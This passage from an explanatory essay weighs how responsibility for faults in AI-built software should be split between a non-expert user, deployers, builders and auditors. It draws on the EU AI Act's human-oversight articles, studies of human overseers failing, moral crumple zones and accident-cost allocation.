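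Another of Anthropic's engineers mentioned a warning from the history of programming languages. When languages began to manage memory automatically, most programmers lost a deep understanding of how memory works. Hardly any of them needed it, because a few specialists kept that understanding and built it into the languages everyone else uses. That arrangement works as long as the specialists keep practising, but at the AI companies, the people who say they have stopped reading the code are specialists.

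## Who is responsible when the user could not have understood?

Engineers who no longer read their agents' code at least work for companies that can answer for the result, but the bicycle repair shop owner has no employer to answer for hers. Suppose strangers copy her customer list, and a swindler starts phoning people about the bicycles they left with her. She published the site, and the company behind the coding agent had told her to check it, but no check she was able to do would have revealed the fault.

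The European Union's AI Act gives providers and deployers separate oversight duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market. The deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

### Articles 14 and 26

Under Article 14, in the European Commission's official text, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseers to:

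- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

The rule is stricter when a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control.

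Article 26, also in the Commission's text, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer with reason to think the system endangers people must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

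Neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Shortly before the first date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

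### Which everyday tools fall outside

The high-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan, and examining visa applications. According to the European Commission, the vast majority of AI systems in the EU, such as spam filters and video games, pose minimal or no risk, and the Act sets no rules for them. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that most smart-home appliances also fall outside the high-risk class, because a failure would usually mean discomfort or a higher energy bill. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines, but that duty is unrelated to oversight.

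Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has no duties under the Act, because it exempts personal use from deployers' obligations. The shop owner uses her agent for business, so she is a deployer, but building a booking site is not on the high-risk list. The finished site is ordinary software that an AI wrote. It follows fixed rules when a customer books a repair, so it probably isn't an AI system itself.

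Her position would change if she asked a chatbot to rank applicants for a mechanic's job. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), anyone who gives a general-purpose tool a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's obligations. She might then have to meet Article 14's design requirements for a system she did not design. She might also have to appoint a competent overseer when she is the only person in the shop who could fill the role.

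The draft guidelines would also put some general-purpose tools in the high-risk class from the start. If a company presents its tool as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. This could cover many popular chatbots, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

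### Competence or a stop button?

Article 14 regulates design. A provider can comply by making a system that a suitably trained person could understand and stop, even if the person who actually oversees it understands very little. Article 26 goes further and formally requires the overseer to be competent. A deployer who appoints someone without the necessary competence breaks the rule, even if that person has a stop button.

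It doesn't specify how much competence is necessary or how to find out whether an overseer has it. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or requires testing them on known errors. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Small firms often treat an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. The chart shows who is supposed to notice errors, but not whether that person is able to notice them.

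On a strict reading, Article 26 could bar deployers from using any system whose output nobody can competently check, because they could not appoint a competent overseer. On a lenient reading, "necessary" competence means whatever training the provider's instructions recommend. No court has had to choose between the two readings, because the article does not apply yet. The Commission plans further guidelines on complying with the high-risk rules, and these may narrow the gap.

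The amendments relaxed a related duty that also applies to ordinary tools. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Under the new wording, shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. An employer can now comply by offering a reasonable course, even if staff learn little from it.

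The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* proposed a more direct approach before most of these rules took effect. It described an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's bad recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. But it noted that child-welfare workers had corrected an algorithm's wrong advice, so it would be a mistake to base a law on the assumption that oversight always works or that it never does.

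An employer could use the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend to test an overseer at little expense. Suppose the employer plants 20 in her normal work. If she would catch only half of such errors in the long run, she would have about a 2 per cent chance of catching 15 or more. A score of 15 is therefore good evidence that she catches more than half of errors like these, but it is not evidence of how well she catches other kinds.

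### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most evidence shows people cannot do what any of these policies rely on them to do.

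The restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to get around, because an agency can simply have an official approve each result unread. Discretion gives officials real power, but they often use it badly. Police in London thought a facial-recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overruled algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and this raised the number of people in jail. Policies that ask for meaningful involvement don't define it, but they generally expect the overseer to understand the algorithm, be free to disagree with it and consider all the relevant information.

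Green's second objection is that such rules can do harm by making a faulty tool look acceptable. The developer of COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, admitted that it makes mistakes and told staff to override it where appropriate. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in sentencing, expecting them to exercise discretion. If judges can't tell which predictions are wrong, their discretion offers little protection, but it still helps to justify the tool. Green adds that vendors and agencies can then blame bad results on the officials who approved them.

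The evidence that people are poor overseers is strong, although Green also mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. It is harder to show that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt bad tools, because without such a rule an agency might reject the tool or might use it with no human involved.

This objection applies less to the AI Act than to the laws on solely automated decisions. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft guidelines state that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. A provider of recruitment software therefore can't avoid the rules on data quality, accuracy and record-keeping by adding a human reviewer. The objection applies more directly to the coding agent, which faces none of those rules, so the advice to check the results may be its user's main safeguard.

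Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval. If the same principle applied to companies, the maker of a coding agent would have to test whether non-programmers can find faults in the websites the agent builds before relying on them to do so.

### Overseers who knew the AI was biased

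The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking or human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

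About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic. Those who saw a recommendation could always choose the other applicant.

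They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI and became a preference for men when they used the discriminatory one.

Automation bias does not explain this well, because people didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They may have wanted to pick the better performer, since most of them would have earned more by following the AI, even the discriminatory one. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

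The experiment used simple prediction models and tested resistance to bias rather than the ability to judge difficult work. But these overseers had much of what Article 14 requires, including a warning about the system's flaw, an explanation of its recommendations and the power to override them. The result was still discrimination against women. An overseer who understands the problem can therefore still fail if nobody has given her a reason to act on it.

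### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when something goes wrong in an automated system, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to shield the passengers from the full force.

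One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but it meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They made serious mistakes, and early accounts put much of the blame on them. But the panel had misled them about whether the valve was closed, which they needed to know to stop the leak.

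A person in a moral crumple zone can still be partly at fault. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The backup driver had been looking at her phone. American investigators also found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but had not classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

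The shop owner is partly in the same position. Before the site went live, the agent might have asked "Publish?" and recorded her yes. After the leak, that record would make it look as if she had reviewed the site and accepted the risk. She controlled the launch but had no way of detecting the fault. The warning to check the results would also help the company more than it helped her, because it didn't explain what to look for.

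In the EU, data-protection law would also make her responsible for keeping the customers' details reasonably secure, because she decided to collect them. If a customer claimed compensation for a breach of that duty, she could avoid paying only by proving that she was in no way responsible for what caused the damage.

But unlike Elish's operators, who were employees running equipment that others had chosen, she chose the tool, profits from the site and could have left out the phone numbers. Her customers had no say in any of this, so it would be odd to leave them with the loss just because she didn't understand the software.

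### What each party can know and change

Someone other than the user could be partly responsible. The candidates differ in what they know about a failure and what they can do to prevent it.

| Who is responsible | What they can know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| User | What she wanted and which information is private | Her request, the tool's access, whether to launch |
| Organisation that deploys the tool | How its staff use the tool and which errors come back | Choice of tool, training, workload, second reviews |
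| Builder | How the tool fails across millions of tasks | The model, default settings, warnings, automatic checks |
| Independent auditor | Whether the builder's claims hold for the cases examined | Nothing directly, but it can publish its findings or withhold approval |

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent builds 10,000 sites and 2,000 of them leak data. If every site owner pays a developer £200 for a check that finds 90% of leaks, the owners spend £2 million and prevent 1,800 leaks, at about £1,100 each. If the company that makes the agent spends £200,000 on an automatic scan that finds 60%, it prevents 1,200 leaks, at about £170 each. The company should clearly act first, although 800 leaks would remain.

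At the hosting service Supabase, for example, a default setting left agents' tables open. The companies involved could change it once for everybody, while each owner would first have to discover that it existed.

Builders can still escape much of the cost. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and can make its manufacturer pay for harm from a defect without proof of negligence. It covers injuries, damaged property and the loss of data kept for private use, but a breach of privacy alone is not enough for a claim. A customer whose phone number leaked would have trouble using the directive against the company that made the agent.

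Responsibility within a company can also become too vague to be useful. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks the builders of the riskiest models to say who does what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four jobs: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. Under the code, builders must give the people who do these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power, none of which the shop owner has for a similar job.

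An organisation that deploys a tool can often spot a pattern in errors that a single user might put down to bad luck, because it hears from many users. It can also make sure the person who approves the work has time to read it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares. The correct rule was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason why the customer should have known which page to believe.

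Auditors can examine what users and deployers can't, such as a builder's test results. They can also check whether the builder's staff understand their own code, as in the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. But auditors see only samples, and they rarely know what a particular user asked for. If an auditor found that an agent protects customer lists on 99 sites out of 100, a site owner still wouldn't know whether her site was the exception.

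### What should stay with the user

The builder has much more software expertise than the owner, but she has to tell it what she wants. A table of names and phone numbers could be a customer list or a public directory of cycling clubs. Only she knows which it is, how long a gear hub takes to repair, and whether a mistake would embarrass her or ruin her. She also decides which jobs to hand over, and could have rented a standard booking service or kept the paper diary instead.

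Leaving her some of the cost also makes practical sense. If the builder paid for every failure, she would have little reason to test refunds or mention that a regular customer pays monthly. The builder might also protect itself by refusing to make websites for anyone without a developer, which would stop people from building even harmless sites for choirs and school fairs.

Not understanding the work doesn't always excuse the person who took it on. Roman lawyers held a mule driver liable if he was too inexperienced to hold his animals when they bolted and trampled someone, even if he had done his best. They reasoned that nobody should take on work when he knows, or ought to know, that his weakness will endanger others. On this view, the owner would be at fault for putting customers' details online when she couldn't tell whether they were safe, rather than for missing the leak.

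Whether she ought to have known depends partly on what the builder told her. If it advertises that anyone can launch a secure shop in an afternoon, she has less reason to suspect a danger. She would bear more of the responsibility if it had warned her that agents often leave customer data exposed and suggested having someone check the logins. A reminder that AI can make mistakes is too vague to have that effect.

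It seems fair, then, to hold her responsible for what she asked for, the access she gave the agent, the faults she could see and any specific warnings she ignored. The builder is the better candidate for responsibility for common silent defects, especially those caused by its own default settings. Her failure to say that the customer list was private doesn't seem to be her mistake, even though only she could have said it. She wouldn't have said it to a human web developer either, and a competent one would have locked the list without asking.
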